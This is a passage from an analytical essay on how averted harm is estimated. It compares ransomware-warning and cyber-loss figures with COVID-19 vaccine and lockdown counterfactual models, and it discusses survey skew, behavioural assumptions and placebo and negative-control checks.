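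Greene writes that early alerts prevented encryption "in at least 154 healthcare organizations in 2023", but this figure probably began as a count of organisations warned. The HIPAA Journal's *CISA Pre-Ransomware Alerts Helped 154 Healthcare Organizations Save Millions in Costs* reports that CISA sent warnings to 154 healthcare organisations in the programme's first year. Both statements can be true only if every warning to a healthcare organisation worked, and the same article notes that some of the programme's warnings arrived after the gang had encrypted the files. A similar misreading turned "up to $1 million" per Emotet incident into an average.

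The following table shows how the estimate for the 4,300 warnings depends on the unit loss and the success rate.

| Source of the unit loss | Loss per attack | All warnings stop an attack | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints, 2022 | $14,400 | $62 million | $6 million |
| Average payment per Hive victim | $77,000 | $330 million | $33 million |
| Gootloader | $650,000 | $2.8 billion | $280 million |
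| Implied by CISA's estimate | $2.1 million | $9 billion | $900 million |

The first two rows understate total harm because they leave out most of the cost of an attack. Only the Gootloader row has a unit loss that comes from recorded cases and could plausibly include most of the victims' costs. It suggests that the warnings averted hundreds of millions of dollars in harm if one in ten worked, and $1.4 billion if half did. CISA's $9 billion would then be several times too high, unless the warned organisations were much larger than Gootloader's victims. They may have been, since CISA focuses on critical infrastructure.

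A few warnings may account for much of the total. CISA credits one of them with preventing a $350 million attack on a public transport organisation, and 26 cases of that size would alone add up to $9 billion. It would help to know how CISA valued its largest cases, how many recipients found an intruder, and how many removed it before encryption. CISA probably has some of this information, because DeGrazia says it sends researchers anonymised feedback about what happened after their tips.

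### When a few victims suffer most of the loss

Averages are unreliable when losses are this uneven. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that extrapolating from a survey of 1,000 people to a population of 200 million multiplies every reported dollar by 200,000. A single reported loss of $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 respondents were victims, and 19 lost $500 each while the last reported a loss of $50,000.

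| What the last victim reports | Total in the survey | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $59,500 | $11.9 billion |
| $5,000 | $14,500 | $2.9 billion |
| $500 | $10,000 | $2 billion |

If the last victim lost $5,000 but typed an extra zero, the survey overstates national losses by $9 billion. Underreporting could not cancel this error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who lost $500 and reports no loss lowers the estimate by only $100 million. Florêncio and Herley conclude that reporting errors push these estimates upward.

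Real surveys have come close to errors of this size. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, researchers discarded two of almost 5,000 answers because they did not appear to describe identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. A few unusual answers are a likelier explanation for these swings than identity theft falling by two thirds and then more than tripling.

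Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey may miss the people with the largest losses. If one person in 20,000 loses $1 million, the national loss is $10 billion. About 95% of surveys with 1,000 respondents will include no such person, giving an estimate of zero for these losses. Most of the others will include one, giving an estimate of $200 billion. The estimates would be close to the true loss only when averaged over many surveys.

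Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely to respond, the estimated share of victims will be about five times the true share.

The critique is old and deals mainly with consumers, but losses among organisations appear to be even more uneven. In the surveys and complaint data that Florêncio and Herley examined, the average loss was typically four to fourteen times the median. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found an average of about $16.8 million in a database of recorded losses, nearly 160 times the median of about $108,000. More than 90% of the events cost less than the average.

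Based on these data, ten averted attacks would be worth $168 million at the average loss and $1.1 million at the median. The median describes a typical victim's loss well, but multiplying it by the number of attacks leaves out nearly all the money lost. The average is in principle the right figure to multiply, though it will seldom match what a particular takedown averted. One event in 20 cost more than about $20 million, so ten attacks have a 60% chance of including none that large.

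The average loss may be impossible to estimate reliably. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated the tail index of cyber losses, which measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. At an index of 0.5, a loss 100 times as large is only ten times as rare. Most of the study's estimates were below 0.5, and at any index of 1 or less, the fitted distribution has no finite average. In practice, new record losses keep raising the average, however many cases an analyst has collected.

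Actual losses have a limit, but the average then depends on where the analyst sets it. With an index of 0.5 and a minimum loss of $10,000, the average is $3.2 million if the limit is $1 billion and $32 million if it is $100 billion. Analysts can't determine the right limit from data on past attacks, because nobody has observed enough losses of that size.

The Gootloader average could also depend on one or two cases. If one of the 44 victims lost $15 million, the other 43 lost an average of about $320,000, and leaving out that loss would cut the annual rate from $3.6 million to $1.7 million. The Justice Department could make its figure much more useful by publishing the median and the largest loss.

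Florêncio and Herley recommend disregarding any survey that doesn't disclose its methods or how concentrated the losses are. They also describe a better design, which the Federal Reserve uses to measure household wealth. The Fed surveys a random sample of all households and a separate sample of very rich ones, since these own much of the total. A survey of cyber losses could likewise sample large companies and hospitals separately.

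Even a well-designed survey may not measure the loss per attack. A CISA review of cost studies includes Cisco's figures for each company's most damaging breach, the insurer Hiscox's average for all of a company's incidents, and the law firm BakerHostetler's average cost of investigating an incident. Multiplying the number of averted attacks by Cisco's figure would overstate the harm, because most attacks are not a company's worst. Using BakerHostetler's figure would understate it, because an investigation is only part of the cost.

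### What better loss data exist

Criminals' records, such as Qakbot's payment list and Hive's control panel, are the best data on ransoms, but they don't show what victims spent on repairs or how much business they lost. Insurers have better records of these costs. Natarajan, then CISA's deputy director, announced a working group that would combine insurers' anonymised loss data with information about their customers' security measures. Researchers at Stanford would analyse the data. The group aims to find out which measures work, but the same data could be used to estimate the loss per attack. The data would still leave out uninsured companies and, presumably, losses that a policy doesn't cover.

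Mandatory reporting would fill more of the gaps. Once CISA issues the final rules, a 2022 US law will require critical infrastructure organisations to report serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, reports that CISA missed deadlines in October 2025 and May 2026, and it had still not issued the rules in late September 2026. One security executive estimates that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The law exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, so outside researchers will depend on the statistics CISA chooses to publish.

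Britain announced a similar plan on 3 December 2026. Medium and large organisations would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours and send a second report after 28 days (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). An earlier proposal would have covered all victims. Reporting is now voluntary, and just over 300 businesses reported an attack in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The same announcement puts the cost of cyber attacks to British organisations at almost £15 billion a year, but the figure fails Florêncio and Herley's test because the announcement gives no method or median.

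The second British report could record early repair costs and lost sales, if the government asks for them. But 28 days is too soon for most legal claims, and some organisations take months to rebuild their systems. To get a complete figure for the unit loss, the government would have to ask at least a sample of victims again a year or two later.

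## Simulating a world without vaccination

Vaccination studies mostly avoid the problem of putting a monetary value on harm, because they can report deaths instead. But they have no comparison group unaffected by the vaccine, because a campaign reaches most of a country within months and also protects unvaccinated people by reducing the number of infected people they meet. Epidemiologists therefore simulate what would have happened without the vaccine.

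### Fit, remove, rerun, subtract

Suppose an outbreak passes through an invented town of 1 million people after half of them have had a vaccine. The vaccine fully protects 80% of recipients and does nothing for the rest, so 600,000 people are unprotected. One infection in 200 is fatal, and 941 people die. In the simplest transmission model, the share *a* of unprotected people who catch the disease satisfies

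a = 1 − exp(−R·s·a)

Here s is the unprotected share of the town, and R is the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Fit the model to the deaths. At one death per 200 infections, 941 deaths mean 188,200 infections, or 31% of the unprotected. An R of 2 produces that share.
2. Remove the vaccine by setting s to 1.
3. Rerun the outbreak with the same R. About 80% of the town catches the disease, and 3,984 people die.
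4. Subtract. The vaccine averted 3,043 deaths.

A simpler method is to multiply the number of people vaccinated by their risk of infection, the vaccine's effectiveness and the risk of death. With the simulation's 80% infection risk, this gives 500,000 × 0.80 × 0.8 × 0.005, or about 1,600 deaths averted by direct protection, among people whom the vaccine made immune. The other 1,450 or so come from indirect protection, because immune people don't pass the disease on.

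The simple product also requires the infection risk without vaccination, which nobody observed. An analyst who instead used the 31% observed in the half-vaccinated town would estimate about 630 deaths averted, a fifth of the simulated figure.

The simulation's estimate depends on the assumed fatality rate, which could be wrong. If the analyst assumed that one infection in 400 was fatal, the same 941 deaths would mean twice as many infections, and the model would need an R of about 2.6. Without the vaccine, it would then give about 2,270 deaths, so the estimate of deaths averted would be about 1,330. Both versions reproduce the observed deaths exactly, so a good fit doesn't show which fatality rate is right.

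### Estimates without a transmission model

In *Assessing the impact of Australia’s mass vaccination campaigns*, Lin, Demirhan and colleagues (2024) applied the COVID-19 death rate observed among unvaccinated people over 50 in New South Wales to all 2.9 million residents of that age, for each of 48 weeks from August 2021. After correcting for waning immunity and for the falling number of people left to infect, they estimated 21,250 deaths without vaccination. The state recorded 3,495, so vaccination averted about 17,760 deaths (80% interval 16,610 to 18,920).

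Lin and colleagues call their estimate conservative because unvaccinated people benefited from everyone else's immunity. However, fewer than 5% of people over 50 were unvaccinated in 2022. If this group was frailer or less careful than average, its death rate would overstate the rate the whole population would have had without vaccination.

Brazil vaccinated older people first, so younger people could serve as a rough comparison group. In *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*, Ferreira, Marquitti and colleagues (2022) used deaths among people in their twenties to predict deaths among the over-60s without vaccination. Deaths in the two groups had moved together before vaccination, but deaths among the old then fell relative to deaths among the young. From the difference between predicted and actual deaths, they estimated that vaccination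 had averted 58,644 deaths by late August 2021 (95% interval 53,785 to 63,952).

This figure is a lower bound. If vaccinating the old also reduced infections among the young, the comparison group improved too, and the method doesn't count that part of the benefit.

### Crediting deaths to a year of vaccination

Childhood vaccination has gone on for so long that analysts must also decide which year to assign an averted death to. A girl vaccinated in 2019 against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, might otherwise have died of it in 2060. An analyst can count the averted death in 2060, in the year of her birth or in 2019.

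*Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* (Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues, 2021) combined 21 models from the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a network of research groups, with at least two models for each disease. Each group ran its model with and without vaccination, using the same 200 random sets of parameters, so that the difference reflected the vaccine alone. In these simulations, vaccination from 2000 to 2019 averted 50 million deaths (95% interval 41 to 62 million), including deaths that would have come later in the recipients' lives.

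To estimate the deaths averted by one year's vaccinations, the consortium divides the total deaths averted by the total number of people vaccinated, then multiplies this ratio by the number vaccinated that year. It uses this method because rerunning every model without that year's vaccinations would take too much computing. If a programme vaccinates 10 million children over 20 years and averts 50,000 deaths, the ratio is 5 per 1,000, so 600,000 vaccinations in one year avert an estimated 3,000 deaths. The consortium calculates separate ratios for routine vaccinations and special campaigns.

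The shortcut lets a funder compare one year's spending with the deaths it will eventually avert. It is less reliable for comparing years, because where better treatment has made a disease less deadly, an average ratio underestimates the deaths averted by early vaccinations and overestimates those averted by recent ones.

The estimated number of deaths averted varies considerably with which deaths are counted. An earlier consortium study of 98 countries estimated that vaccination would avert 69 million deaths occurring between 2000 and 2030, but 120 million over the lifetimes of people born in those years. Toor and colleagues estimated 97 million for vaccinations given in the same years, though across 112 countries.

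### The estimate of 154 million lives

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths between June 1974 and May 2024, a period covering 50 years of a World Health Organization (WHO) programme to make vaccines available everywhere. Measles vaccination accounts for 93.7 million of the deaths averted and tetanus vaccination for 27.9 million. Children under five make up 95% of the total.

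The researchers used three kinds of model. For measles and polio, they simulated transmission in all 194 WHO member states for the full period. For eight other diseases, they extended the consortium's results to countries and years they didn't cover, partly by fitting curves that relate the cumulative number of vaccinated people to the cumulative deaths averted.

For diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and tuberculosis, they worked backwards from estimated deaths. In its simplest form, the calculation is

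deaths without vaccination = observed deaths ÷ (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

With 80% coverage and 90% effectiveness, 100 observed deaths imply about 357 without the vaccine, so the vaccine averted about 257. This estimate becomes very sensitive to coverage and effectiveness when protection is nearly complete. With the same 100 observed deaths, raising coverage to 95% more than doubles the estimated deaths averted, to about 590.

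Shattock and colleagues give no meaningful range for their estimate of 154 million because some of the underlying models and coverage data came without uncertainty estimates. They warn against treating the intervals they computed as bounds on the total. They consider the total conservative because it omits smallpox, COVID-19 and several other vaccines. It also stops at May 2024, which leaves out most of the future benefit of hepatitis B vaccination.

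In this estimate, each death averted adds 58 years of life on average. In one global estimate for COVID-19 vaccination, the figure is about six years, because most of the people saved were old. The same number of lives saved therefore represents almost ten times as many years of life in the first estimate as in the second.

### Two estimates for COVID-19

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, applied the four steps to 185 countries and territories, excluding China. Their model divides each population by age and tracks infection, hospital care, loss of immunity and vaccination. For each country, they found the values of R over time that best reproduced the deaths. They then simulated the epidemic again without vaccines from 8 December 2020 to 8 December 2021.

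Because many countries record deaths poorly, they did this once with officially reported COVID-19 deaths and once with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. Where countries had not published excess deaths, they used modelled estimates from *The Economist*.

| Countries by income | Deaths averted, fitted to reported deaths | Deaths averted, fitted to excess deaths |
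|---|---|---|
| High | 6.4 million | 8.0 million |
| Upper-middle | 2.9 million | 4.2 million |
| Lower-middle | 5.1 million | 7.4 million |
| Low | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| All | 14.4 million (13.7–15.9) | 19.8 million (19.1–20.4) |

The ranges are 95% credible intervals. They are narrow because they reflect uncertainty about R and vaccine effectiveness, but not about the fatality rate or how people would have behaved without a vaccine.

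Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, used the simple product instead:

lives saved = people × share who would have been infected × fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness

They applied it separately to different age groups, to care-home residents, to the periods before and after the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, and to people vaccinated before and after their first infection. The total is 2.5 million lives saved by October 2024, or one for every 5,400 doses. Changing one input at a time gives a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, and changing two gives 1.0 to 6.0 million. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* reports the same estimate, with the range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, for the version published in *JAMA Health Forum*.

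Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that known side effects caused roughly 20,000 deaths, mostly among very frail nursing-home residents. Subtracting these deaths would lower the total by less than 1%.

The gap is wider than the headline figures suggest, because the 2.5 million covers almost four years, while Watson and colleagues' figures cover one. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate only 1.1 million for the period before Omicron. Watson and colleagues' estimate from reported deaths is 13 times as high, and their estimate from excess deaths is 18 times as high.

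### One age group with both sets of inputs

The difference is easiest to trace in a single group, people aged 60 to 69. Ioannidis and colleagues assume that 46% of the 598 million people of this age had a vaccine before Omicron and before any infection. Without it, 20% of them would have caught the virus, and 0.506% of those infections would have been fatal. At 75% effectiveness, vaccination averted about 209,000 deaths. (The paper's own table gives 194,753, about 7% less than its stated inputs produce.)

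In Watson and colleagues' model based on reported deaths, 18.1 million people would have died in one year without vaccines, or 0.29% of a population of about 6.3 billion. Ioannidis and colleagues' fatality rates average 0.19% across the world's age distribution. Even if everyone had caught the virus exactly once, those rates would have to be about 1.5 times as high to produce 18.1 million deaths, which means roughly 0.78% for people in their sixties.

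| Input for ages 60–69 | Ioannidis, main estimate | Ioannidis, most favourable values | Reconstructed from Watson's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated before infection | 275 million | 275 million | 275 million |
| Would have caught the virus | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Fatality rate | 0.506% | 0.86% | 0.78% |
| Effectiveness | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Deaths averted | 209,000 | 804,000 | 1.8 million |

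The last column shows one combination that fits Watson and colleagues' total, not the values they entered. An infected share of 50% and a fatality rate of 1.56% would give the same answer. The reconstruction also applies a full year's risk to people vaccinated partway through the year, and it ignores deaths from second infections and overloaded hospitals, both of which the model includes. Still, it shows that the gap comes mainly from the product of the infected share and the fatality rate.

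Waning protection matters less. Ioannidis and colleagues lower the assumed vaccine effectiveness to 75% before Omicron and 50% afterwards, partly to allow for waning, and argue that Watson and colleagues relied on short-term estimates that were too high. But raising effectiveness from 75% to 100% would increase the result by only a third.

Indirect protection also explains a modest part of the gap. Watson and colleagues ran an extra scenario in which the vaccine protected recipients but did not reduce transmission. Direct protection alone accounted for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths averted, so including indirect protection raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.3. Ioannidis and colleagues leave out indirect protection, arguing that protection against infection was modest and faded quickly, and that vaccinated people may have taken more risks.

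### Which inputs are more believable

Ioannidis and colleagues' fatality rates would give 14.8 million deaths if everyone in the world had caught the virus once before Omicron. They cite an estimate that 44% of people had caught it by mid-November 2021, which would mean about 6.5 million deaths before allowing for vaccines. That is close to the 5.5 million in Watson and colleagues' model of reported deaths, but far below the 18 million in their model of excess deaths.

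If the excess-death figure is correct and COVID-19 caused those deaths, fatality rates must be nearly three times as high. The simple product is proportional to the fatality rate, so the 2.5 million would become about 7 million.

Ioannidis and colleagues consider global excess deaths extremely uncertain. They take most of their fatality rates from pre-vaccination studies that tested samples of the population for past infection. They add that better treatment may have lowered the rates by 2021, in which case even their estimate would be too high. However, most of their data come from rich countries.

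Watson and colleagues treat reported deaths as a minimum, because WHO estimated that 40% of the world's deaths in 2020 went unregistered. This is convincing for the poorest countries, where the estimate of COVID-19 deaths by December 2021 is about 37,000 based on reported deaths and about 1.1 million based on excess deaths. But the excess-death figures may be too high in some countries. In Iraq and Sudan, the model could not reproduce those figures because too few people were left to infect.

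Regional studies suggest that 2.5 million is too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite estimates of 1.6 million lives saved in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023 and 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. These add up to more than their own global total, without counting the United States or India. Another global estimate, in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, is more than twice Ioannidis and colleagues' figure for the whole period before Omicron.

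The New South Wales data support the same conclusion. Infecting every resident over 50 once would have caused about 7,000 deaths at Ioannidis and colleagues' average Omicron fatality rate for over-50s worldwide, whereas Lin and colleagues estimated 21,250. The earlier Delta wave and an older population explain some of the difference, and frailty among the unvaccinated might also contribute.

Other evidence suggests that Watson and colleagues' figures are too high. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* (He, Ali and colleagues, 2022) also fitted a transmission model to reported deaths and removed the vaccine. It estimated that vaccination averted up to 1.8 million deaths by mid-November 2021 in 12 countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. That is 7 per 10,000 people, compared with a worldwide average of 23 per 10,000 in Watson and colleagues'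 estimate based on reported deaths. Since both studies used simulations, the choice between simulation and multiplication can't be the only reason that other estimates are lower than Watson and colleagues'.

A total of several million lives saved over the whole period looks more plausible than either headline figure, though these studies cover different places and dates and can't give a precise number. Monica Gandhi, a doctor who wrote an editorial alongside the Ioannidis paper, accepted "a likely 2.5 million lives saved" as a substantial benefit, according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. The benefit is substantial at any of these values, but her remark doesn't establish which fatality rate or infected share is right.

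### If people had been more careful

The estimated share of people who would have been infected without vaccines depends partly on an assumption about behaviour. Britain, for example, lifted restrictions in 2021 because so many people had been vaccinated, and contacts rose. Watson and colleagues assume the same rise in contacts in a world without vaccines. They chose not to adjust for this because nobody can say how governments and the public would have responded. As a result, they estimate the largest effects in countries that vaccinated widely and then reopened, and small effects in countries such as New Zealand, which kept the virus out.

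Ioannidis and colleagues' assumption of 20% implies much more caution. Only a fifth of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus before Omicron, over an average of about half a year. Infections would have been hard to keep that low if societies had reopened without a vaccine. Assuming 10% instead changed their overall total to 2.0 million, and assuming 40% changed it to 3.6 million.

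Suppose that without a vaccine, the invented town's residents would have reduced their contacts, and that R would have fallen by the same proportion.

| Reduction in contacts without a vaccine | Deaths without a vaccine | Deaths the vaccine averted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,984 | 3,043 |
| 10% | 3,662 | 2,721 |
| 25% | 2,914 | 1,973 |
| 50% | 0 | −941 |

At a 50% reduction, R falls to 1 and the outbreak never takes off. The vaccine then appears to have caused 941 deaths, because it allowed the town to live normally and accept some infections. This doesn't make the vaccine harmful, because it also gave people the freedom to meet, a benefit that a count of deaths doesn't include.

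He and colleagues ran this test on real epidemics, reducing transmission in the world without vaccines by 10%, 15%, 20% or 50% from 16 April 2021 onwards. The estimated number of deaths averted changed little unless the reduction exceeded about 25%, but at 50% some estimates turned negative, as in the invented town. The 25% threshold is approximate because they published no scenarios between 20% and 50%.

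Modest caution probably made little difference because the virus was so contagious. In the simple model, a virus with an R of 4 infects 98% of people, and cutting contacts by a quarter still leaves 94% infected. With an R of 2, the same cut lowers the share from 80% to 58%.

The test is reassuring only if people would have reduced their contacts by less than a quarter, and they may well have reduced them by more. Daily contacts in Japan fell by about 50% during the pandemic, according to *Continuing to be cautious*, a set of repeated surveys. Contacts did not rise after people were vaccinated, whereas studies in European countries found an increase. Holding behaviour constant is more defensible for Japan in one respect, because vaccination itself did not make people less careful.

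But that evidence comes from a country with few infections. Kayano, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the COVID-19 vaccination program in Japan, 2021*, estimated that without vaccination 63.3 million people, about half the population, would have caught the virus between February and November 2021. It is hard to believe that the Japanese would have changed nothing in response. Probably many would have stayed at home and the government would have tightened its advice.

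Some models remove other precautions along with the vaccine, which produces much higher death estimates. Ogden, Turgeon and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases*, estimated almost a million deaths in Canada without restrictions or high vaccination. A model by He and colleagues that removed only the vaccine estimated that vaccination averted about 79,000 deaths there. Crediting the vaccine with preventing almost a million deaths would therefore include deaths that the restrictions prevented.

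*Modelling COVID-19 transmission dynamics in Laos* separates the effect of vaccines from the effect of changes in behaviour. Its model gives 1,154 deaths with neither and 257 with vaccines alone, so vaccines avert 897 deaths in a population that takes no precautions. They would avert fewer in a population that was already careful, because fewer people would be in danger.

Vaccines and caution can also reinforce each other, which makes the credit impossible to divide neatly. *Public Health Impact of the MVA-BN Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak*, a review, estimates cases averted in the United States:

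- 8,096 by the vaccine alone
- 5,478 by changes in behaviour alone
- about 45,400 only because both happened together

The large joint effect makes sense if neither measure alone could push R below 1 but the two together could. If people would have changed their behaviour anyway, the vaccine averted about 53,500 cases, which is its own effect plus the joint effect. If they wouldn't have, it averted only 8,096. Crediting the joint effect to both measures counts it twice and gives a total of about 104,000 cases averted instead of 59,000. Attributing the whole loss from a ransomware attack to each of the three botnets behind it is the same error.

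### Why takedowns are harder to simulate

Although vaccine estimates disagree 13-fold, they rest on better evidence than takedown estimates. Researchers can measure a vaccine's effectiveness by randomly assigning volunteers to get it or a placebo. Police can't run a similar trial of takedowns, because they can't randomize seizures across hundreds of separate booter markets. Vaccine trials rarely include enough deaths to measure protection against dying, so estimates also rely on observational data, in which healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. But the range for this protection that Ioannidis and colleagues consider before Omicron, 40% to 85%, spans only about a factor of two. The best data on the 2022 booter seizures include a 95% interval from a 3% to a 62% fall in attacks, a factor of 20.

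Deaths are also easier to count than ransomware attacks. Many countries register nearly every death, and elsewhere researchers can estimate the total from surveys or excess mortality. Most ransomware victims never report an attack, and nobody keeps a register of attacks that researchers could use to calculate an excess.

Finally, the spread of a virus is easier to simulate than the decisions of criminals. Spread depends on contacts and immunity in ways that an equation can describe, so researchers can remove the vaccine and run the equation again, though they also have to account for variants such as Delta and Omicron, which weakened the protection that vaccines gave. A botnet operator can read the police announcement, register a new domain the same day and tell customers where to go. To simulate a world without the takedown, researchers have to predict what a small group of criminals would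 have chosen to do, and they can't learn that from trials or death registers.

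## Testing whether an estimate deserves belief

Published estimates of averted harm can disagree tenfold or more, and a news report usually gives only one. A reader who can't redo the calculation can still check it in several ways. The first is to check the counts it uses, because even a good model can't produce a reliable estimate from bad data.

### The counts

In February 2010 Microsoft obtained a court order against more than 270 domains linked to the Waledac botnet. A Microsoft analyst who tracked the spam reaching business email customers compared the figures from before and after the order. According to Microsoft's *What do my stats say on Waledac's takedown?*, spam from Waledac hardly changed, but spam from another botnet, Rustock, fell almost to zero the next day, which had never happened before.

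The drop in Rustock's numbers, which had looked like a success for the takedown, came from a faulty reporting script. The analyst had considered this possibility, but it seemed less likely than Rustock depending on Waledac's domains, because no other botnet showed the same drop. A second set of figures then showed that every botnet's numbers had gone wrong on 23 February. The remaining finding, that the takedown had made little difference, agrees with Edwards and colleagues' later result for Waledac.

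When a count changes suddenly on the day of a takedown, it helps to check whether the same change appears in places the takedown could not have affected. If it does, the counting system is the more likely cause. Data from another organisation are a better check than another chart made with the same script.

Sound counts can also differ because they measure different things. *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009) reports that spam fell by 50–75%, depending on the observer, after the hosting company McColo went offline in November 2008. ITPro's *Worldwide spam spewing server taken down* gives a common estimate of 35–50% and one security company's figure of 80%. Edwards and colleagues found a fall of only 17% in the first week, but they counted the addresses that sent spam, not the messages. All these figures could be right if the machines that McColo controlled sent far more spam than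 most. An analyst still has to choose one, and using 80% instead of 35% more than doubles the estimate of spam averted.

### Placebo dates

A placebo test runs the same analysis where no intervention took place, most simply on other dates. Researchers took down the Grum botnet in July 2012, but one analyst's chart of Grum spam also showed dips about a week before the takedown and in late June. In Microsoft's *Researchers knock out the Grum botnet*, the analyst's explanation for these dips was "I don't know". If a series often falls without a takedown, a fall after one is weak evidence that the takedown worked.

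An analyst can test the estimate by pretending that a takedown happened in each of, say, 100 ordinary weeks and estimating its "effect" each time. Suppose there was a 20% fall after the real takedown. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation if only three of the 100 placebo weeks show a fall that large, but if 30 do, the fall is within ordinary variation, even if the regression result is statistically significant.

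If the analyst tried several start and end dates for the takedown's effect and kept the best fit, they must do the same for the placebo weeks. The placebo weeks must also cover the same season, so Christmas 2021, when police seized no booters, is a relevant but awkward comparison for the seizures of December 2022.

### Placebo outcomes

A placebo can also be an outcome that the intervention should not affect but the suspected bias would. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. A difference between the groups in that outcome reveals the bias.

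*Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* (Lyth, Spreco and colleagues, 2026) covers 245,696 people aged 65 and over in south-east Sweden during the winter of 2024–25. About two thirds of them received that season's vaccine. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and country of birth, vaccinated people had a 75% lower rate of hospital admission for COVID-19 (95% interval 70% to 79%).

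The negative control was death from any cause within six months. Most deaths at that age are unrelated to COVID-19, so the two groups should have died at similar rates. But after the same adjustments, the vaccinated group's death rate was 43% of the unvaccinated group's.

COVID-19 could not have caused most of that gap in deaths. Before adjustment, unvaccinated people had 5.5 more deaths per 100,000 person-days than vaccinated people, but only 1.2 more COVID-19 admissions. The likelier explanation is the healthy vaccinee effect: people who are dying or very frail often don't get vaccinated, so the vaccinated group is healthier before the vaccine has any effect. Consistent with this, the vaccinated group's death rate was 0.34 times the unvaccinated group's in the first 90 days and 0.60 times afterwards, presumably because many of the frailest unvaccinated people had died by then.

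The bias would greatly inflate an estimate of averted deaths. There were 2,607 deaths among vaccinated people, and dividing by 0.43 gives about 6,060 deaths without the vaccine, or 3,460 averted. Yet at 75% effectiveness, only about 900 of the vaccinated people would have gone to hospital with COVID-19 without the vaccine.

A failed negative control shows that the groups differ, but not how wrong the main estimate is. Lyth and colleagues tried to measure the error by simulating a population with less of the bias. They removed everyone who had died, counted unvaccinated people with two serious conditions as vaccinated, and stopped adjusting for other illnesses. Estimated effectiveness fell to 69%, which would reduce the number of admissions averted from about 670 to 500. But it rose to 74% when they restored the adjustment for illness, so part of the drop came from omitting that adjustment,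 and 69% can't be treated as the estimate corrected for bias.

The data on people who had skipped the previous year's vaccine may offer better evidence. In this subgroup, death rates among the vaccinated and unvaccinated were much closer (a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.07), so the negative control shows little sign of bias. Effectiveness was 65%, but the interval runs from 34% to 82% because only ten vaccinated people in the subgroup went to hospital.

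Takedowns have possible negative controls too. If police shut down a botnet that steals bank passwords, an analyst could look at reports of romance fraud, which needs no malware. If those reports fell at the same time as reports of bank password theft, that would suggest that fewer people were reporting crime, or that something had reduced fraud in general.

### The lockdown estimate under other models

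An estimate can pass these tests and still depend on one model's assumptions. A dispute over lockdowns shows how much an estimate can change when researchers apply a different model to the same data on deaths.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They worked backwards from deaths to infections several weeks earlier. In their model, the reproduction number R could change only when a government introduced one of five measures: social distancing advice, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, or lockdown. R fell from an average of about 3.8 to 0.66. They estimated that 3.1 million deaths were averted (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million), compared with a counterfactual in which R stayed at its starting value in each country. They attributed an 81% reduction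 in R to lockdown.

Flaxman and colleagues called the scenario without interventions "illustrative only". They expected that people would have become more careful without orders, which makes the estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted too high, though overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the number of deaths. People soon cited the study's estimates without these caveats. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman says that the measures "have saved about 3.1 million lives". *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state cited the study in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

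Voluntary caution could have made a large difference. In the simplest transmission model, 98% of the population is eventually infected if R is 3.8. If people had voluntarily halved their contacts, 77% would have been infected, and if they had cut them by 70%, less than a quarter would have been. Slower spread would also have delayed many of the deaths until after 4 May.

Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, compared this model with a second one the same Imperial College team had used for the United States. In the second model, R depends on how much people moved, as recorded by Google, and can fall gradually before a lockdown. The table gives R at about the time each lockdown began, in the analysis up to early May.

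| Country | Model with government measures, day before lockdown | Model with mobility, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 1.11 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 4.83 |

In the mobility model, R had fallen below 1 before lockdown took effect in four of the ten countries that locked down, so their epidemics were already shrinking. Both models' fits to daily deaths looked about equally good, but the mobility model did better on three statistical measures of fit. A third model, which included both mobility and government measures, showed no clear effect of lockdown with data up to May, but did show one with data up to July.

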